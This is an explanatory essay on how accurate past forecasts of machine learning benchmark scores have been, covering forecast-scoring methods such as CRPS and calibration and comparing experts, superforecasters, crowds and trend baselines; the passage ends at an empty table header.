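# How accurate forecasts of machine learning benchmark scores have been, and what explains the errors

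## Benchmarks, forecasts and how errors are measured

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Since 2021, experts, professional forecasters, internet crowds, statisticians using fitted curves and, more recently, language models have tried to predict the scores that AI systems would reach on particular benchmarks by particular dates. Many of those dates have passed, so we can now check the predictions. Some were much too low, others were close, and a few were too high.

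Several explanations have been proposed for the errors. Scores may rise more slowly as they near the maximum. Test items may have leaked into training data, which would inflate scores. Some benchmarks include only items that models got wrong when the benchmark was built, so early scores may be a poor guide to later ones. The errors may also come from the forecasters themselves and the detailed terms of the questions they answered. Before choosing among these explanations, one needs to know what a score measures, what the forecaster was predicting, and how to measure the error.

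### What a benchmark score is

MATH, a collection of competition math problems, is a convenient example because many groups have forecast scores on it. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gathered 12,500 problems from high school contests and split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A system writes out a solution and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program then compares that answer with the reference answer, ignoring trivial differences such as 0.5 for 1/2. The score is accuracy, the percentage of test problems on which the two answers match, regardless of whether the reasoning is sound.

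The first language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. They also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. These human scores are rough, because a score of 50% on 20 problems has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. On all 5,000 problems the standard error is about 0.7 points, so random variation in which problems were chosen is too small to explain the forecast errors that people argue about.

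A benchmark score depends on how a model is tested as well as on the model itself. Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on technical writing, held the MATH record in mid-2022 with 50.3%. According to Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, almost 17 points of that came from generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. Such choices (prompting, tools, repeated sampling, computing time) are called elicitation. The score also depends on which problems are included. In *MATH Level 5*, an outside evaluation, Epoch AI runs models on only the 1,324 hardest test problems, with one fixed prompt. Its results aren't interchangeable with the scores developers announce for their own models, though both may be called MATH scores.

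Most forecasts are of the state of the art (SOTA), the best score that any eligible system has reached on the benchmark by a given date. SOTA never falls unless a score is corrected. It also depends on how many teams try the benchmark, because a capable model can't raise SOTA on MATH if its developers never run it on MATH. For this reason, Steinhardt counted papers as part of his 2022 forecast. He estimated that, at the recent rate of about 1.7 record-setting language model papers a year, there was an 18% chance of a year with none.

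### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question has to be specific before anyone can score the answers. "How good will AI be at mathematics next year?" is too vague. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) is a usable example from Metaculus, a website where anybody can post probability forecasts. The question opened on 4 July 2022, closed on 29 June 2025 and drew 60 forecasters. Its rules came from an earlier contest on Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, had commissioned that contest.

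Under the rules, which Steinhardt reproduces, the quantity to forecast is the best performance on a specified benchmark by 30 June of each year. A model may work through intermediate steps before answering, and its developers may train it in any way that does not use the test set. The model need not be publicly available, but the result must be published in a paper or through an official channel of an industry laboratory, such as a company blog post. Nobody has to reproduce the developer's result for it to count. Steinhardt decides ambiguous cases. He was also forecasting on the same question, and he called this dual role "a bit sketchy", though he expected most cases to be clear.

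Small differences in a question's wording can affect which scores count. The companion question on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, excluded models trained specifically on MMLU data and deferred to a public leaderboard in doubtful cases. A commenter under Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) pointed to an early clarification that ruled out calculators and scripts for Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). The text of the 2022 question on MATH has no such ban. When GPT-4 with a code interpreter reached 84.3% in August 2023, the score arguably counted for the 2022 question but not for the 2021 one.

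Resolution means settling a question by its stated rules, which gives the value to compare with the forecast. The MATH question for June 2023 resolved at 69.6%. The paper that reported this score also included a method that scored about ten points higher, but the question's rule on training data excluded it. A resolved value therefore depends on the question's rules as well as on what AI systems can do, and some of what looks like forecasting error can come from those rules.

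### Who makes the forecasts

Five kinds of forecaster appear in the record:

- Domain experts work in the field in question, here mostly machine learning.
- Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments.
- Open crowds consist of whoever signs up to a site such as Metaculus, which combines their forecasts into one distribution.
- Fitted curves are statistical models that continue past scores along some axis, such as time, model size or computing power.
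- Language models state probabilities in answer to a prompt, sometimes after searching for news.

The largest direct comparison of the first two is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the tournament had 169 participants and that 38 of its near-term questions, including some about AI benchmarks, had resolved by mid-2025.

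The MATH paper contains an early example of extrapolation from a fitted curve. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. They took this as a sign that progress would need new methods rather than bigger models. The calculation may have been a sound estimate of what would happen if nothing else changed, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

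Researchers have tested language models' forecasts on questions that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs, as *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes. Otherwise, a model whose training data run to the end of 2023 may reproduce a score from that summer instead of forecasting it.

The groups also read each other's work. In July 2022, Steinhardt forecast a median score of 71% on MATH for June 2023, then raised it to 73% after seeing the Metaculus crowd's 74%. Some tournament participants cited his blog. Agreement between experts and crowds is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

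### Putting a number on the miss

A full forecast is a probability distribution over possible scores. Forecasters usually summarize it with a median and an interval. The forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to fall above or below the median. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side.

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts next June's best score on a benchmark using a normal distribution with a median of 60% and an 80% interval from 50% to 70%. The standard deviation is about 7.8 points, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre. The best score that June turns out to be 72%.

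The forecast error is the resolved score minus the median forecast, in percentage points, so a score of 72% and a median forecast of 60% give an error of +12. A positive error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. The average error over many questions is the bias, which shows whether a group tends to forecast too low or too high. A group with errors of +12 and −12 has zero bias, even though each forecast missed by 12 points. The error also ignores stated uncertainty, so a forecaster who said "60, give or take 2" would get the same +12 as one who gave a wider range around 60.

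The percentile of a result does take the forecaster's uncertainty into account. It is the probability that the forecaster gave to a score at or below the one that occurred. A result of 72 lies 1.54 standard deviations above the median, near the 94th percentile, so the forecaster had given a score at least that high a chance of about 6%. Such a result is surprising but is not by itself a sign of incompetence. Steinhardt checked his own 2022 forecasts this way a year later and found the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Beyond about the 99th percentile, the measure barely distinguishes small misses from large ones. A result five points outside a forecaster's range gets nearly the same percentile as one thirty points outside it.

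Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the resolved value. Over many questions, 80% intervals should contain it about 80% of the time. Coverage doesn't depend on how far a result falls outside the interval. In the invented case the interval ended at 70, so the forecast counts as a miss, just as it would have if the result had been 95. The gap was even smaller on the resolved MATH question, where Metaculus shows the middle half of the crowd's forecast running from 70.71 to 79.53 and the result was just below it, at 69.6.

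A forecaster can get perfect coverage by answering "between 0% and 100%" every time, but those intervals are uninformative. Measuring coverage reliably also takes many questions. With ten independent questions, a forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still have six or fewer results fall inside them about one time in eight. Questions about benchmarks are seldom independent, since one strong new model can raise several records in the same month.

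Calibration, the broader idea behind coverage, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and the results fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distributions. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated. By this standard, always answering "0 to 100" is poor forecasting because the range is so wide.

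A forecast with a good median can still misjudge the chance of extreme results, so comparing medians alone can miss differences between forecasts. In 2022, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the tournament gave almost the same median for the 2024 score on MATH, 80.7% and 80% respectively, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. A forecaster's 95th percentile is the score they think the result has a 5% chance of exceeding. By August 2023 the Metaculus crowd, with another year of information, put the chance of a result above Steinhardt's 95th percentile at 7% and above the experts' at about 15%. The actual result was not yet known, so the crowd's forecast was only a stand-in for it.

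### The continuous ranked probability score

It would be handy to have a single number that penalises a wrong centre and a wrong width together. The most common choice for quantities like these is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and a result y,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

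F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the score will be x or lower. Once the result is in, the right answer for each threshold x is 1 if the result was at or below x and 0 if it was above. The formula squares the gap between the forecast probability and the right answer, then adds up the squares over every threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that this is a Brier score, the standard squared-error penalty for yes-or-no forecasts, summed over every question of the form "will the result be at most x?"

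A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better, and only a forecaster who put all the probability on the exact result scores zero. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, first define the score with a minus sign, so that higher is better, and then reverse it. They note that the CRPS is in the same unit as the quantity being forecast, here percentage points, and that it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number with no uncertainty. The CRPS is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating what they believe.

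For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, and with z for the number of standard deviations between the median and the result, the integral has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. In the invented case σ is 7.8 and z is 1.54, which gives 7.8 × (1.35 + 0.24 − 0.56), or about 8.0 points. That is less than the error of 12, because the forecaster had admitted some doubt and gets credit for it.

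The table keeps the median at 60 and varies only the width.

| 80% interval | CRPS if the result is 72 | CRPS if the result is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| none (60 exactly) | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 58 to 62 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| 50 to 70 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 30 to 90 | 7.9 | 5.5 |

The very wide forecast scores slightly better than the original if the result is 72, but three times worse if the result is 60. One question is not enough to judge whether an interval was well chosen, so people compare forecasters by their average score over many questions. If the median is 60 and the result is 72, no normal forecast can score below about 7.1, however wide it is.

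The CRPS also has weaknesses. It doesn't show whether progress was faster or slower than expected, so it has to be reported with the signed forecast error. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that forecasts at the same overall distance from the true distribution get the same expected score, even if their mistakes are very different. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means deciding which mistakes matter. The CRPS also treats every percentage point alike, although going from 90% to 95% halves the remaining failures and going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of them. Using a log-odds scale is one remedy.

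Calculating the CRPS requires the whole distribution, but for some forecasts only a median and one or two percentiles are public. The CRPS for those forecasts therefore depends on a guess about the distribution's shape.

### Why a forecast needs a baseline

Whether 8.0 points is a good score depends on how hard the question was. It would be very poor on a benchmark where the record has moved by a point a year, but would have been respectable on MATH in 2022. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations, because otherwise the forecaster's skill gets mixed up with how predictable the outcome was. The remedy is to compare forecasts with a baseline, a mechanical forecast that anyone could have made on the same day without judgement.

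The no-change baseline is the current record, carried forward to the resolution date. Because the record does not fall, this is the lowest result that can reasonably occur, and the baseline's errors are zero or positive. It is more plausible than it sounds, at least over short periods. Steinhardt gave a 12% chance that MATH would see no significant progress in the year after June 2022.

Trend extrapolation continues a curve fitted to past scores. Steinhardt had two scores, 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% at the end of June 2022, and put the gain at roughly 2.9 points a month. Extending that rate for a year gives 85.1%. (The dates imply a rate closer to 2.7 points a month, which gives about 83%, so this baseline is itself approximate.) The actual score of 69.6% was 19.3 points above the no-change baseline and 15.5 below the 85.1% trend baseline. Steinhardt's own median forecast of 73% missed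 by 3.4 points, so his judgement improved on both baselines.

Trend extrapolation can give many different baselines, depending on the curve and the period of history chosen. A straight line through those two MATH scores reaches about 120% by mid-2024, which is impossible. Steinhardt expected progress to slow and guessed that it would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Because that adjustment relied on his own judgment, the 71% is a forecast rather than a baseline.

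In the invented case, suppose that the record was 50% when the forecaster made the prediction and had risen by 16 points in the previous year. A no-change baseline predicts 50%, and a trend baseline predicts 66%. Because each baseline is a single number, its CRPS equals its absolute error, which is 22 for no change and 6 for the trend. The forecaster's score of 8.0 is much better than the first and worse than the second. Meteorologists express this comparison as a skill score, which for the CRPS is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to the baseline's. The forecaster's skill score is about 0.64 against no change and −0.33 against the trend. The comparison slightly favours the human, because the baselines get no credit for expressing uncertainty. A stricter test would give each baseline an interval based on the size of past yearly changes.

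Some evaluators compare forecasts with chance, a third and much weaker standard. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of the forecasts at question close did better than a uniform distribution over the relevant range. A forecaster who has looked up last year's score should find this standard easy to beat.

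### What an explanation of the errors has to predict

Almost any forecast miss can be explained afterward. A score above the forecast can be attributed to leaked test items, and one below it to a benchmark where scores were already close to the maximum. Because such explanations can fit any record, an explanation deserves some credence only if it predicts which benchmarks will show forecast errors and whether those errors will be positive or negative.

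Leaked test items push scores up. If leakage explains the errors, they should be positive (scores above forecasts), largest on benchmarks whose questions and answers have been on the internet for years, and small on tests whose items are newer than the models. Flattening of scores near the top of the scale should instead produce negative errors, mostly for forecasters who extrapolated in a straight line, so it can't explain a score of 72 when the median forecast was 60.

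Contamination and a benchmark's ceiling cause forecast errors only to the extent that forecasters fail to anticipate them. If forecasters add five points because they expect test items to leak, and the leak raises the score by five points, it causes no error. Showing that a benchmark is contaminated or near its ceiling is therefore not enough to show that this explains the forecast errors.

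## Scores that rose faster than forecast

The Hypermind contest that Steinhardt commissioned opened in August 2021 and took entries until the end of September. It had four questions about benchmarks and two about computing power. For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. More of the $30,000 total was reserved for later years, from $3,000 for the 2022 forecasts to $12,000 for the 2025 forecasts. Professional forecasters on Hypermind typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, so they had practice at this kind of forecasting.

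Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. Something-Something v2 consists of short videos of people handling objects, and a model has to name the action. The fourth is a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which an attacker alters each photograph's pixels to make the model misclassify it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Place in the forecast distribution |
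|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | far upper tail |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% | far upper tail |
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher | upper tail, but not negligible |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | somewhat lower | lower tail, but not negligible |

The best score on MATH was 37.6 percentage points higher than forecast. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, noted in 2023 that the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score on MMLU was about 11 points higher than forecast, and both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The MATH error is still much larger if we allow for the different starting points by comparing ratios of right to wrong answers. Forecasters expected the best system to get one MATH problem right for every seven it got wrong, and it got about as many right as wrong. On MMLU they expected four right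 answers for every three wrong ones, and the result was about two to one.

A no-change forecast would have done worse than the forecasters on both MATH and MMLU. When the contest opened, the MATH record was 6.9% and the MMLU record about 50%, so carrying them forward gives errors of about 43 and 18 points. The forecasters expected the MATH record to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast at the time. Google published a result above 50% three years before that date, on the last eligible day of the contest.

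Both large errors were on tests of language models. The video forecast was only a little low, and the forecast for CIFAR-10 under attack was too high. So the contest is good evidence that forecasters underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence about machine learning as a whole.

### Whether better forecasters would have seen it coming

One possible explanation is that Hypermind, the forecasting website, capped the standard deviation that forecasters could enter, at limits that varied by question. Such a cap makes intervals too narrow, so a result can look more surprising than the forecasters would have found it.

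Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, published his forecasts and complained about the cap when he made them. He had predicted slower progress than the crowd on every question about the pace of AI, and the MATH result was even further outside his distribution than the crowd's. Afterwards, he estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval without the cap. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. The cap may therefore explain some of his apparent overconfidence on MMLU, but it explains little of his error on MATH.

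Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters he chose for their track record and interest in AI. They used a tool that didn't limit the shape of the distribution, and gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the record on MATH would be above 50.3% in 2026. Because the record can't fall, their forecast implies a lower chance, presumably much lower, of reaching that score four years earlier.

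Hardly any machine learning researchers wrote down numerical forecasts in 2021, so their accuracy is harder to judge. Steinhardt had said that the Hypermind forecasts predicted faster progress than he expected, and he believed that he was already more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them that the dataset was pointless because models were so far from solving it. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt calls this evidence about experts anecdotal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence about the experts of 2021 when it cites his work as showing that both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress.

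### Forecasts made after the warning

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began just before the MATH result came out, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants had time to learn from the Hypermind contest, and some did. *AI forecasting two years in* quotes one who cited the 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

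Participants underestimated it again, though by less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the last row refers to AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
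|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmark scores, the probabilities are most naturally read as the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. On that reading, the QuALITY result was only slightly above what experts thought most likely, and the MATH and MMLU results were near the 79th and 75th percentiles of their forecasts. Well-calibrated forecasters often make errors of that size. The superforecasters did worse, giving three of the four outcomes less than a 10% chance. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that about once in 270 tries. The questions aren't independent, so the true chance is higher.

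The superforecasters had started out much lower. In July 2022 their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was only 55%, which *AI forecasting two years in* attributes to their missing the new record of 50.3%. They may have run short of time, and the experts may have heard about the record before their first forecasts were due. The superforecasters had raised their numbers by October, but in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd still saw a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. It saw a 30% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. The final probabilities of 9.3% for MATH and 7.2% for MMLU suggest that both scores fell just inside the superforecasters' range.

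The tournament's forecasts can be compared with the simple baselines only across all 38 resolved questions, which include bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Individual participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or an extrapolation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that they beat the trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that mechanical forecasts do well on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which were the subject of many of the questions.

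A no-change forecast would not necessarily have done well on AI benchmarks. On MATH, it would have kept the score at 50.3% through 2024. The actual score was evidently higher than the AI experts' median forecast of 80%, so the no-change forecast would have missed by more than 30 points. The human forecasts were also too low, but far closer.

The same participants who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology, so a general reluctance to predict change can't explain their errors. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The two groups expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 and 0.32 million tonnes that year, respectively, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

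### Benchmarks against other measures of AI progress

A similar split appears within AI. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in four categories for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. For each, Prieto calculated the percentile at which the result fell in the crowd's final forecast. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, by a margin small enough to be chance. These errors cancelled out, so the percentiles for all the questions together were spread about evenly and showed no sign of overall bias.

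In a regression, benchmarks differ significantly from each of the other three categories (p < 0.01). A second test, which compares confidence intervals, is slightly less conclusive for the economic questions. Both tests treat the questions as independent, which may make the differences look more significant than they are.

The evidence that benchmark scores beat expectations is stronger than the evidence that other measures fell short of them. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, asked whether the pattern might be a statistical artefact. Prieto replied that he was about 80% confident that the crowd really had underestimated benchmarks up to then, but less sure of the opposite bias in the other categories, which had fewer questions. The largest errors on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency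 miners. Some measures in these categories also have little to do with AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and another counted new papers over six months, which may depend mainly on conference deadlines.

Prieto didn't think unlucky timing explained the biggest surprises, since none seemed to come from a paper that beat the record by a wide margin just before the deadline. He found no common cause, either. When the crowd was too optimistic, it tended to miss by a lot, with the result more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

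The crowd's accuracy was modest. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all continuous questions on Metaculus. This score is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability density a forecast gave the true value divided by the density a uniform forecast would have given it. In base 2, a score of 0.70 means a ratio of about 1.6, and 2.17 means about 4.5. Mühlbacher thought the comparison unfair because many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat, although he had found no link within the tournament between accuracy and the time left to resolution.

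Mühlbacher also argued that the finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform distribution is little evidence of skill, good or bad. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two fair dice would beat a uniform forecast only two times in three, because the rest of the time the dice land on a sum to which the perfect forecast gives a lower probability than the uniform one does.

Prieto found no general bias in forecasts on the 34 questions that had resolved from an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020. The forecasters were a mix of AI safety experts and people with top records on the site. There were too few resolved questions to look at benchmarks separately.

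### The expert panel's forecasts since 2025

By 2025, AI forecasters had seen several years of underestimates, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best place to check whether they had adjusted. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

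In the fourth round, between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best accuracy on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the median expert's 2030 forecast about five years early. The best score for 2026 can't be lower, so the median expert's forecast for that year will be at least 19 points too low. The top quarter of superforecasters, though, predicted at least 60% by 2030.

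However, a score of 33% on this test means 5 problems out of 15. A reader commented on the institute's post that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but not all the same one. Together they had solved three, or 20%. GPT-5.2 added two more to the total, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the jump from 7% to 33%.

Luck may be part of the reason for the high score. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. A record is also the best of many attempts. If ten models of that ability each took a separate test of 15 problems, at least one would get five or more about 39% of the time. The forecast was still too low, because under the rules a lucky record counts as much as a deserved one. The problem set also changes over time, which gives models new chances to get lucky. Forecasters who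 had accounted for luck would have predicted a record some way above what they believed the models could do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth round of forecasts, which included a question about the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At a success rate of 80%, the median expert expected the best horizon by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. The superforecasters' median was 3.5 hours and the public's was 3 hours. On 8 May 2026, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes.

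The public's median was already too low in May, and the other two predicted almost no change for the rest of the year. In May the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. Extrapolating that trend gives about 11 hours by the end of December, three times what the experts expected. The question is still open, and the final value may depend as much on METR's test tasks as on the models, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

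The panel may also have underestimated progress on ForecastBench, a benchmark that grades AI systems and people on their forecasts of future events. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the fifth round, from February 2026, in which superforecasters were the most bullish group. Their median date for AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score was 2028. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the subject. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

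The claim that an AI system has matched superforecasters, though not beaten them, is contested. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that forecasters on the market questions are given the current market price with each question. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. If Dominus is right, a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of forecasting ability, and it's too early to say that the 2028 forecast was wrong.

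### Experts compared with superforecasters

These records are weak evidence that experts forecast better than other groups. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt ranked the groups on MATH and MMLU, partly by their forecasts for June 2023. He put the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the AI experts in the persuasion tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeats much of this ranking as a result about who was best calibrated. But Steinhardt was ranking himself on only two resolved questions, and he acknowledged that the sample was small. A year earlier he had concluded the opposite, that experts were even further off than the Hypermind forecasters.

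The stronger evidence comes from the persuasion tournament, where experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Some of the experts' advantage probably came from better information, since they were more likely to know about a record set that week. A few people also knew things that weren't public. One participant in both contests wrote that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had seen GPT-4's score months before its release. An expert who knows only that a strong model is coming also has an advantage.

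The experts may also just have been more inclined to expect rapid change. They predicted faster progress than the superforecasters on the climate questions too, where it made them less accurate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would produce this pattern without any special insight into AI.

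Discussion between experts and superforecasters did not reliably improve their forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion left both groups' views on existential threats largely unchanged. The experts did change their forecasts on at least one AI question, the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. They started well above the superforecasters and came down a long way, while the superforecasters went up a little. Both groups ended between about $100 million and $180 million. Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that this was far too low and that a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, in which case the experts' revision made their forecasts less accurate.

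Experts have also made poor forecasts of milestones that have no numerical score. Planned Obsolescence describes two surveys of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group. Those surveyed in 2016 were reasonably well calibrated, though games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected and language more quickly. In mid-2022, researchers thought it would take years for AI to write an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months. Deciding when a milestone has been met takes more judgement than reading a benchmark score, but the milestone's wording is unlikely to explain an error of years.

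The difference between the groups has since become small. In the fourth LEAP round, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, and that the experts usually expected more progress where they disagreed. On METR's time horizon, the superforecasters' median is only six minutes higher than the experts'.

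## Forecasts that were close or too high

A few weeks after the 2022 results for MATH and MMLU, several groups forecast scores on the same two benchmarks for June 2023. Most of the forecasts were close. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had been slightly too optimistic. He was slightly too pessimistic on MMLU, where GPT-4's 86.4% fell at the 66th percentile. A forecast of no change on MMLU would have been about 18 points too low.

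The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day, 17 July 2022, were similar to Steinhardt's but tended to be a little higher. The difference helped on MMLU more than it hurt on MATH, so he judged the crowd slightly more accurate than himself.

Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August, and could read Steinhardt's published forecasts and reasoning before they finished. On MATH they arguably beat him, because their range was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU the result was far outside their range, as it had been the year before. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that Hypermind's median for MMLU, then 72.5%, was too low. He estimated that combining two existing models, Google's Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would give 74.2%, which was more than the median forecaster expected after another year of research. One participant suspected that less informed forecasters kept their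 forecasts closer to the current record because Hypermind plotted it on the page.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The next good test covers more benchmarks and many more people. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report 421 respondents after filtering. Every question was optional, and between 345 and 380 people answered each of the five about benchmarks:

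- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a system can score above 1.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems taken from real Python projects.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld has about 360 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.
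- FrontierMath has several hundred very hard math problems whose answers a program can check.

The respondents were far from representative of AI experts. According to AI Digest (2025), the organisers promoted the survey through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. Epoch AI, in a review written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the group as fairly junior. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

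| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
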